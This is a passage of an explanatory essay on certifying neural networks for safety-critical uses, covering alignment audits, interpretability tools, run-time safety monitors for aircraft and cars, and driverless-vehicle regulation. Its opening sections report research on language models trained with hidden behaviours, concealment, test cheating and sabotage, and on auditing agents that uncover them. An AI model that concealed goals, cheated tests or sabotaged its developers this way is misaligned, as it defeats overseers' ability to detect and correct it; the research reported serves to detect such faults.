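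Four teams are too few to show how much the data mattered. Even if access to the data made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without data. But the result is consistent with the chest drain case, where an auditor could also find the drains most easily in the training images.

The AI company Anthropic later repeated the game many times with AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often when auditing other models.

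Results from 2026 are mixed. *Diff Mining* compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after further training. On the model from the game, the words with the largest differences included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of the 52 claims. "AI" also ranked near the top, which pointed to the common theme. To use this method, an auditor needs the earlier version of the model, which a developer could easily supply.

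Sheshadri and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of tools. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring one country's interests. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
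| Chat, plus a helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that forces the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal values meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. Tools that examine them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger concealment training. Trying to make the models more honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

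Part of the trouble was the auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. In one case an interpretability tool correctly pointed to programming contests, but the agent never worked out that the model it was auditing was cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

### When an audit finds nothing

The best-known of the internal tools is the sparse autoencoder. It tries to break down a network's internal activity x into a sum

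x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

in which nearly all the z's are zero at any moment. Each direction d is meant to stand for one concept, such as "regulation" or "recipe". For one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, this tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested such tools in much the same way as heatmaps. They fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained only the rest. The best of these partly random versions scored 0.87 for how easily people or programs could interpret the directions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 for making targeted changes to a model's answers, compared with 0.72. A good score on these measures therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses.

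Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequently active. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a dangerous mistake may depend on a concept that the network rarely uses.

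Other internal tools may do better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, which can retrieve information that model has learned to withhold. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, these models were among the strongest internal tools and revealed the bias against regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

An internal tool is still useful for raising suspicions, because the auditor can confirm them by testing the model's behaviour. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. On the hardest models in the comparison, the average success rate was 22%. At that rate, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8%. Even at 58%, the best tool's rate across all models, the chance falls only to about 4.5%.

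Faults are easier to find when nobody has tried to conceal them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. An X-ray network that relies on chest drains is closer to this case because it has not been trained to conceal anything. However, it cannot answer questions, and an auditor would not think to ask about drains.

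### Learning mechanics

Auditors have to start over with each network, but a theory of training could apply to all of them. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it describes how weights move during training, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They offer five lines of evidence. The uses in the right-hand column are inferences from their examples.

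| Line of evidence | Example | Possible use in certification |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that mathematicians can solve | Networks made only of linear steps learn the strongest patterns in the data first | Warning that faint patterns may be missing |
| Limits of infinite size | Very wide networks either keep their initial internal features or adapt them to the data, depending on how engineers scale the output | Knowing when a simplified analysis is valid |
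| Simple empirical laws | Average loss on new data falls along a predictable curve as the network, data and computing power grow | Estimating the benefit of more data before collecting them |
| Separating the effects of training settings | With the right scaling, the best learning rate for a narrow network also suits a wide one | Training fewer trial versions, which keeps the test set fresh |
| Universal behaviour | Networks of different designs develop similar internal representations | Judging whether two networks can back each other up |

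The last row is a concern for designers who use a second network as a safeguard. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. Networks that converge in this way may also make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs did in Leveson and Knight's experiment. The degree of similarity depends on how it is measured, so the finding is a reason to test pairs of networks for shared errors but doesn't prove that they will have them.

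One of the empirical laws is simple enough to work through. It concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards in its most curved direction. For a single weight w and a bowl-shaped loss L = ½sw², the sharpness is s and the gradient is sw. A training step with learning rate η gives

w(new) = w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

Each step therefore multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With η at 0.01 and w starting at 1, the outcome depends on s:

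| Sharpness s | Multiplier | w after one, two and three steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Settles at the bottom |
| 200 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | Swings back and forth for ever |
| 250 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | Flies off |

The boundary lies at s = 2/η, here 200. When training uses all the data at every step, a real network's sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there, which researchers call the edge of stability. The loss of a real network isn't a perfect bowl, and once the weights begin to swing, the shape of the loss pushes them towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Calculations based on this explanation closely match the path of the weights in experiments.

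This is a law with a number that anyone can check. An auditor could use it to judge whether a record of a training run is plausible, but it gives no information about which pedestrians a network will miss.

### Average behaviour and rare failures

Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour, and the sharpness law shows how far that can be from a guarantee about the worst case.

Suppose a network finishes training at the bottom of its loss curve with a sharpness of 200, and rounding then moves its weights by a total distance of 0.01. The average loss rises by at most about

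½ × 200 × 0.01² = 0.01

If the training set has 100,000 pictures, this small increase could come entirely from 100 of them, with the loss on each rising by 10. Under the most common loss for classifiers, a loss of 10 means the network gives the right label a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The law would still be correct even though the network was confidently wrong about those 100 pictures.

Average-case theory could still help with rare failures by showing auditors where to look. If networks learn strong patterns first, an auditor of the X-ray reader should test it on faint signs of disease that appear in few training pictures. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks often behave like the linear networks in this respect, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

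A more ambitious theory might predict how errors spread around the average, including the rare large ones. But testing couldn't confirm its predictions for errors that occur once in a billion inputs, so a regulator would have to take them on trust. Gross and colleagues' proposal to replace worst-case proofs with typical-case estimates has the same weakness. Such estimates would be more useful for cars and for level C components, whose required failure rates are closer to what people can measure.

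Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, and they accept this limit to get a simple account of large ones. But the networks that certifiers find easiest to approve, such as the cruise-level adviser and collision-avoidance controllers, are small, so the theory may not apply to them.

### Replies to the sceptics

Many researchers doubt that a theory of deep learning will ever come, and some point out that competent people have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers have found regularities in them that nobody could have seen before, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a fair defence of the effort, but regulators still don't know when to expect a theory.

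Others say theorists understand only toy models, which are far simpler than a modern language model. Simon and colleagues concede that a full account of language models will take considerable time, but reply that partial theories are already useful. Engineers use scaling laws to decide how to divide a computing budget, and the theory of training settings to avoid tuning a large network from scratch.

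Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is less impressed by such successes. He grants that networks have an advantage over most objects of science, since mathematics and code specify them completely. But he argues that most predictions in deep learning hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them, whereas the law of gravity covers both a falling stone and the Moon. Simon and colleagues' own list of open problems supports him. Researchers have measured many scaling curves, but nobody can yet predict from first principles how steep one will be. A certifier should therefore want evidence that a law holds for the applicant's kind of network before relying on it.

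Another objection is that people care about what a model does, and a theory of how weights change is too detailed to show that. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they think all three are necessary. They hope that theory will show when the assumptions of interpretability hold, for example that concepts correspond to directions and that only a few concepts are active at once. The poor results of sparse autoencoders suggest that interpretability would benefit from such a theory.

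They tell critics who would prefer a theory of data that both kinds of theory are necessary, because a network's behaviour reflects the structure it finds in its data. For certification, the critics may be right to put data first. The chest drains, the missing drones at dusk and the runway marked with an X are all problems with data, and an inspector could understand any of them without knowing how gradient descent works.

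The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think that breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI, and that human oversight will need a theory people can read. Their forecast about breakthroughs looks less secure now that AI systems write very large mathematical proofs, but their point about oversight doesn't depend on it. A certifier can use a theory that AI discovered, as long as people can follow what it predicts and test those predictions on the network being certified.

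## Showing safety without understanding the network

Interpretability and learning theory can't yet fully explain a large network, but authorities already accept some products that nobody fully understands. Drug regulators rely on trials that measure what happens to patients. Aircraft engineers sometimes use an untrusted component alongside a simpler one that can override it. If either method works for neural networks, certifiers don't have to wait for a better understanding of deep learning.

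### Accuracy before explanation

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that medicine should judge neural networks by their tested accuracy, not by whether anyone can explain them.

London accepts that explanations deserve trust in a field like structural engineering, where engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Medical theories have a worse record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial the people who took them had more cancer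 and a higher death rate. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there. A doctor's judgement is often hard to inspect too. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", since a less accurate model leaves more patients undiagnosed.

London also wants regulators to approve a network only for the task on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for named conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues had found that a network predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care.

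He is right about the prediction, but he understates how hard the limit is to find. A test on past patients would have confirmed the network's accuracy, since past patients with asthma had received the extra care. A trial in which the network decided admissions would have exposed the problem, but only by harming some asthma patients. Caruana and colleagues avoided that harm by finding out what the network had learned.

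### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had taken the other side shortly before London's article appeared. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to explanations that people add to a network after it has been trained. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network perfectly could replace it. She wants models that people can read directly.

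Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Using more factors also creates more chances for mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results helped Rudin's team find and fix errors in the data.

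Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns, unlike pixels, already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, for example a bird's throat with a typical sparrow's throat. These are harder to train but have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A radiologist using an X-ray network of this kind might be able to see that it was matching chest drains.

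Rudin also cites a network that used the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, and says a readable model would have exposed this. The researchers who trained the network noticed the problem anyway, so readable models are not the only way to find such faults.

Her main proposal is to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. London could accept both, since neither requires giving up accuracy. Regulators should adopt at least the weaker one, because it would take little effort and would show how often readability and accuracy actually conflict.

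The dispute remains when the readable model is slightly less accurate. Suppose it finds 930 of 1,000 collapsed lungs and a black box finds 950. Choosing the readable model means missing 20 more patients, unless readability prevents other mistakes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer it to greater accuracy. If that preference leads doctors to act on 90% of the readable model's findings but only 80% of the black box's, they treat 837 patients with the readable model and 760 with the black box. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. A trial that measured patient outcomes would capture all these effects, so London's own test could sometimes favour the less accurate model.

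### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Such trials are practical for a network that reads X-rays. Suppose doctors miss 10% of collapsed lungs when working alone and 5% when using the network. If researchers assign patients to the two groups at random, they need about 430 patients with collapsed lungs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is an ordinary size for a medical trial, although makers of AI devices have rarely tested how their devices affect patient outcomes.

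The first difficulty is that software may change several times a year, while a drug's molecule stays the same for decades. If the hospitals in the trial see 20 collapsed lungs a week, they need about ten months to collect 860 cases. A maker that updates its network every three months would by then be selling the fourth version. It could leave the network unchanged during the trial, or show that its changes were too small to matter, but it couldn't just assume that the trial's result applied to the new version.

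Drugs also work under more stable conditions than networks do. Human biology changes little between the trial and the clinic, but a network depends on equipment as well as patients. Rudin notes that new X-ray machines can substantially reduce a network's accuracy. The difference is one of degree, because the people who take a drug often differ from those in its trials.

Drugs usually harm patients one at a time. Researchers could stop the vitamin trial early once they saw the extra cancers. Side effects that resemble common illnesses can stay hidden for longer, but doctors can still change the treatment when they notice them. An autopilot update, however, could reach a whole fleet overnight, and a single mistake could kill everyone on board.

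The biggest difference between drugs and airliner components is the failure rate that society will accept. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients without a fatal reaction shows only that such reactions affect no more than about one patient in 1,000. That may be good enough for a drug against a deadly disease, because untreated patients also die. Airliners already fly safely without neural networks, so adding one would not prevent comparable harm. No trial can demonstrate a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

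London's argument therefore works well for diagnosis and reasonably well for driverless cars, where human drivers set a measurable standard. It does not support approving a level A flight controller on test results. London's own contrast between medicine and structural engineering also counts against extending the argument to flight control, since engineers understand how airplanes move much better than doctors understand depression.

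### How a simple component can supervise a complex one

That understanding of airplanes lets engineers contain a component instead of explaining it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing any item. A checker then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

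For a million items, the checker needs 999,999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need about 500 billion. The result is always correct and usually fast, however the fast program works. Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting.

A flight controller is harder to supervise because there may be no quick way to tell whether a command is the best one. The Simplex architecture, which Sha helped to develop, uses an easier test. It lets a command through if a simple, verified controller could still keep the aircraft stable afterward, and otherwise it switches to the simple controller.

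The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal control software is sophisticated, and a second controller uses control laws originally developed for the 747. The airplane is supposed to stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle. Sha also describes flight guidance software that reaches only level C because of its complexity but sends commands to a level A autopilot. Aviation was therefore already combining components of different assurance levels before anyone proposed including neural networks.

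The monitor has to act before recovery becomes impossible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that the fallback can keep acceptable. A car that hasn't hit a wall is in an acceptable state, but it may be too close to stop. If v is its speed, a its braking rate and t the delay before the brakes act, it can stop only if

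distance to the wall ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 2 + 25 = 27 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore overrule any command that would bring the car closer than that to an obstacle at the same speed. On ice, with braking of only 2 metres per second squared, the limit rises to 102 metres. Engineers can calculate these limits without knowing anything about the network that drives the car, but they need to know the road conditions.

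Fighter pilots have relied on a system of this kind. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system, which works regardless of why a pilot isn't responding, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues note that verification gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't need to repeat it when the controller changes. This avoids the problem that updates cause for drug-style trials. Still, they don't regard the architecture as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

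### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM published a standard for this approach in 2017, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. ASTM expected applicants to use it as a means of compliance for drones, though that requires an authority's agreement. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit some uses on crewed aircraft. It describes run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the conventional practice of checking how a component was developed.

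The table shows the main parts of the architecture, applied to a drone that a neural network flies inside a fixed area.

| Part | Job | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work; nobody has to verify it fully | Neural network that steers |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other safety parts use them | Compares satellite position with other sensors |
| Safety monitor | Looks for unsafe behaviour and chooses a response | Calculates whether the drone can still turn before the boundary |
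| Switch | Passes on one set of commands | Disconnects the network |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Turns the drone back or ends the flight |

According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, everything except the complex function must have the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If a network does the steering and steering is a level A function, the monitor, switch and fallback must all reach level A, but the network doesn't have to.

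The other central requirement is coverage, which means that at every point where the network may operate, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Designers must fill any gap they find or forbid the network from operating there. For example, a drone must not fly in strong wind if its fallback can't land in those conditions, even if the network handles them well.

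One appendix to the standard, by a software specialist at the FAA, describes an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. EASA's guidance excludes such systems, but in this design a conventional recovery function can take over, and the pilot is a second backup. The aim, as Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains, is that any surprises remaining in the learned component should not affect safety.

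Most such monitors watch for immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving (2026)* points out that they don't check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its task within its remaining budget. A drone could avoid every collision and still run out of power over a lake, so a designer would have to add battery level to the monitor's checks.

### When one cause defeats both parts

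Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the failure, an unhandled failure occurs once in a million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the network's failures also defeat the monitor, perhaps because both use the same faulty sensor. If λ is the network's failure rate, c the share of failures with a common cause and m the monitor's ordinary miss rate, then

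unhandled failures per hour = λ × (c + (1 − c) × m)

= 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

That is about one in 10,000 hours, a hundred times worse. Improving the monitor's ordinary miss rate would hardly help, because the common causes account for 99% of the total.

Testing can't easily rule out such causes, just as it couldn't for separately written programs. This network fails once in 1,000 hours, so to meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor may miss only one failure in a million. By the rule of three, engineers would have to see it catch three million failures in a row to show this. Collecting that many failures would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system without a monitor.

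Containment is useful only if engineers can establish the monitor's reliability some other way. For a controller, they can do this by proving that the stopping formula is correct, reading the few lines of code that apply it, and testing the monitor with millions of dangerous commands. Those commands don't have to resemble the network's real mistakes, because the monitor evaluates each command by where it would take the vehicle.

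False alarms also matter. Suppose the fallback causes an accident once in 10,000 takeovers. If it takes over only when the network really fails, about once every 1,000 hours, it causes an accident once in ten million hours. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every ten hours, takeovers and the accidents they cause become about a hundred times as frequent. This is one reason Hobbs and colleagues still want a reasonably good main controller.

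### Cameras and unfamiliar pictures

A monitor for a neural network that processes camera images can't check directly for missed pedestrians, because nobody can write a simple rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of trouble. Out-of-distribution detection, for example, looks for images that differ from the training data.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three such monitors on a network that finds runways. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude suit a normal approach. The second measures properties of the picture, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, and rejects extreme values. The third checks numbers inside the network and rejects those outside their range for correct answers in training. The test used 2,212 computer-generated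 pictures of 79 runways that were new to the network. An answer counted as wrong if the area the network marked didn't closely match the runway.

The first three columns of numbers show results per 1,000 pictures. The last column is a calculation from them.

| Monitors | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
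| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Numbers inside the network | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch nearly half of the mistakes, but they also reject so many right answers that an answer they accept is almost as likely to be wrong as one given without monitors. Some of those rejections are deliberate, since the position monitor is supposed to exclude unusual approaches even if the network handles them correctly. The monitors were also simple, meant to illustrate the categories. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems reject too many answers for safety-critical use.

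They also measured how often the network and a monitor failed together. When they added heavy noise to the pictures, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor that reads the network's internal numbers caught only 6% of these mistakes, compared with 20% on ordinary pictures, because the noise had also distorted the internal numbers. In the formula above, c would be at least 0.9, not the 0.1 used in the example. The monitor that checks picture properties caught every mistake on the noisy pictures, but only by rejecting every picture. With moderate frosted blur, it caught about one mistake in six.

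Unfamiliarity poorly predicts mistakes even without noise. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. They used three established methods to reject pictures that were unfamiliar to the detector, and the share of people found in the remaining pictures rose to at most 65.5%. The detector was missing people in familiar kinds of scene, where there was nothing unfamiliar for these methods to detect.

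Zimmermann and colleagues did much better by training a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal numbers with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Its threshold was set to reject 5% of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. The share of people found in accepted pictures rose to 84.5%, but in rain, snow and fog it rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor is also a neural network with millions of weights, so a certifier would have to ask the same questions about it as about the detector.

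Detecting unfamiliar pictures may be more useful for tracking changes over weeks than for judging each picture within milliseconds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* describes monitors that detect gradual shifts in the data as well as single odd inputs, and that can prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise its safety case. If a monitor normally rejects 15% of pictures at an airport and the figure climbs to 25% in a month, something has probably changed there, and engineers can infer this without trusting the monitor's decision on any one picture.

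### Which functions could pass under existing rules

Containment could work wherever engineers can define the danger using quantities they can measure reliably and have a fallback that is safe to use at any moment. The judgements in the table are inferences from the requirements above.

| Function of the network | What a monitor would check | Fallback | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a cargo drone over empty country | Distance to a fixed boundary | End the flight | Good |
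| Flying a small airplane as its autopilot | Attitude, speed and height | Conventional controller, then the pilot | Good, if the monitor and controller reach the required level |
| Planning a robot arm's work | Whether anyone is within reach, using conventional sensors | Cut the power | Good |
| Cross-checking a trusted landing system by camera | Agreement between the two positions | Keep using the trusted system | Fair, up to level C |
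| Guiding a landing in fog by camera alone | Whether the marked shape is really the runway | Climb away | Poor |
| Spotting people near a robot arm by camera alone | Whether the camera has missed someone | Stop the arm | Poor |

Where a monitor and a fallback can keep the system safe, certification needs no new theory of deep learning, and arguably no new standard for learned components, because ordinary methods can cover the monitor and the fallback. An authority would still have to accept ASTM F3269 or a similar standard. EASA doesn't let designers trade assurance levels inside the machine learning constituent, but a conventional monitor would be outside it.

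The poor cases include most of the tasks for which engineers want neural networks. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues proposed surrounding a landing camera with several different monitors. They judged that a real version would be "extremely difficult" to build and that only the most valuable uses would justify the effort. One difficulty is that the dangerous mistake changes during the approach. Far out, the network might mistake a motorway for a runway, which a monitor could catch by checking the aircraft's satellite position against a map. Close in, the danger is that the network misses a vehicle on the runway, which no map would show.

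A different sensor can make it possible to show safety without understanding the network. A factory could fit a laser scanner that stops the robot arm whenever anything comes within reach. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. But the arm would also stop for stray boxes and passing forklifts, and the factory's managers would soon want to use the camera to restart it when it was safe. Safety would then depend on the network again, because the camera could override the scanner.

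## Approval before use or correction afterwards: cars and medical devices

Driverless taxis on American streets use cameras to recognise people, with help from radar and laser sensors, even though this is one of the tasks that a monitor can't yet supervise well. American hospitals can choose from more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Neither industry waited for a new certification standard for neural networks, so both are good cases for testing whether such standards are necessary.

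### Two models of control

Under prior approval, nobody may sell a product until an authority or accredited body has examined it, as with Europe's type approval of cars. Under the other model, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and sells it. If the maker is wrong, regulators can demand a recall, which for software usually means an update. Injured people can sue, and insurers can raise their prices or refuse cover.

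The United States relies on correction afterwards for cars. Each maker certifies its own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them after they go on sale. If a car has a safety defect, the maker must report it and repair it free of charge, even if the car meets every standard.

These standards cover almost nothing about how a driverless car drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that no human will ever operate. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that such vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but that the standard doesn't cover whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". A car with good enough brakes would therefore comply even if its software failed to detect a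 pedestrian.

NHTSA has known about this gap for years. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it asked the public how to define and assess the safety of driverless cars. It later proposed a voluntary oversight programme but withdrew it. Companies had indicated that few of them would join, and safety advocates thought it too weak. NHTSA's entry in the Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda still describes "no uniform approach" and lists another request for comments for October 2026.

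States fill part of the gap. California requires companies to get a permit before carrying passengers without a driver, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend that permit.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It consists of two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 for countries that use type approval and a parallel "global technical regulation" for countries such as the United States that don't. The American delegation voted for the second text, but it has no force in the United States unless NHTSA turns it into a domestic rule.

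According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185 better, because governments normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation of that kind.

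Both texts centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The maker of a driverless taxi might claim that the taxi won't run into pedestrians in central Hamburg. It would argue that the taxi detects people early enough to stop, and support this with track tests, simulations and drives on real roads. The authority can audit the company, question whether its simulator is realistic and ask for more tests. After approval, the maker has to monitor its taxis, report dangerous events and keep recorded data available.

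The benchmark is a competent human driver, but nobody has quantified it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

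This is a new certification practice for systems with many learned components, and governments agreed on it without any theory of how neural networks learn. It also combines approval before use with correction afterwards, since the approval relies partly on later monitoring to find mistakes that can then be corrected. Its weakness is that an approval office with a handful of specialists may struggle to find a flaw in a safety case written by hundreds of engineers.

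### American tests and American bills

The United States would find it hard to copy this approach, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" instead, so that a maker can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

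Knowing that a car will pass a test doesn't establish that it is safe. Suppose a car approaches a stopped school bus 100 times on a test track and stops every time. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to about 3% of such encounters, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that met 500 stopped buses a day would illegally pass about 15 of them.

Makers can also tune a product to a known test. Volkswagen did so deliberately, with software that detected the laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. European authorities had approved those cars, and American researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road. A developer who retrained driving software until it passed the official test scenes could also produce a car that performed better in the test than on the road, without meaning to cheat.

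Congress has also considered requiring safety cases. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the sale of a driverless system without a safety case and order NHTSA to require one for each version of the software. The maker would have to give the agency the safety case only when asked. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called this "problematic" because the agency would not routinely receive safety cases. The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). By the summer, FutureSearch's *Federal AV legislation signed by January 2027* put the chance of such a law by early January 2027 at 1%.

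Driverless trucks have better prospects. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would give the government two years to write a safety-case standard for them (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Each maker would have to show that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The Trucker's *Highway Reauthorization 2026* reports wide criticism that this is self-certification without enough government testing.

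The critics have a point, because a safety case that nobody outside the company reads gets no more independent review than a declaration. It would still help investigators after an accident by showing what the company had believed about its software and on what evidence.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

Two voluntary documents help makers write such arguments. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole. It lists the topics the argument has to address, including hazards, sensors, machine learning and maintenance, and calls for an independent assessor. It also has developers track measurements that could prove the argument wrong. For example, if a safety case assumes that the car will pass no more than one stopped school bus in a million, and it passes two in a month, the engineers should re-examine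 the argument.

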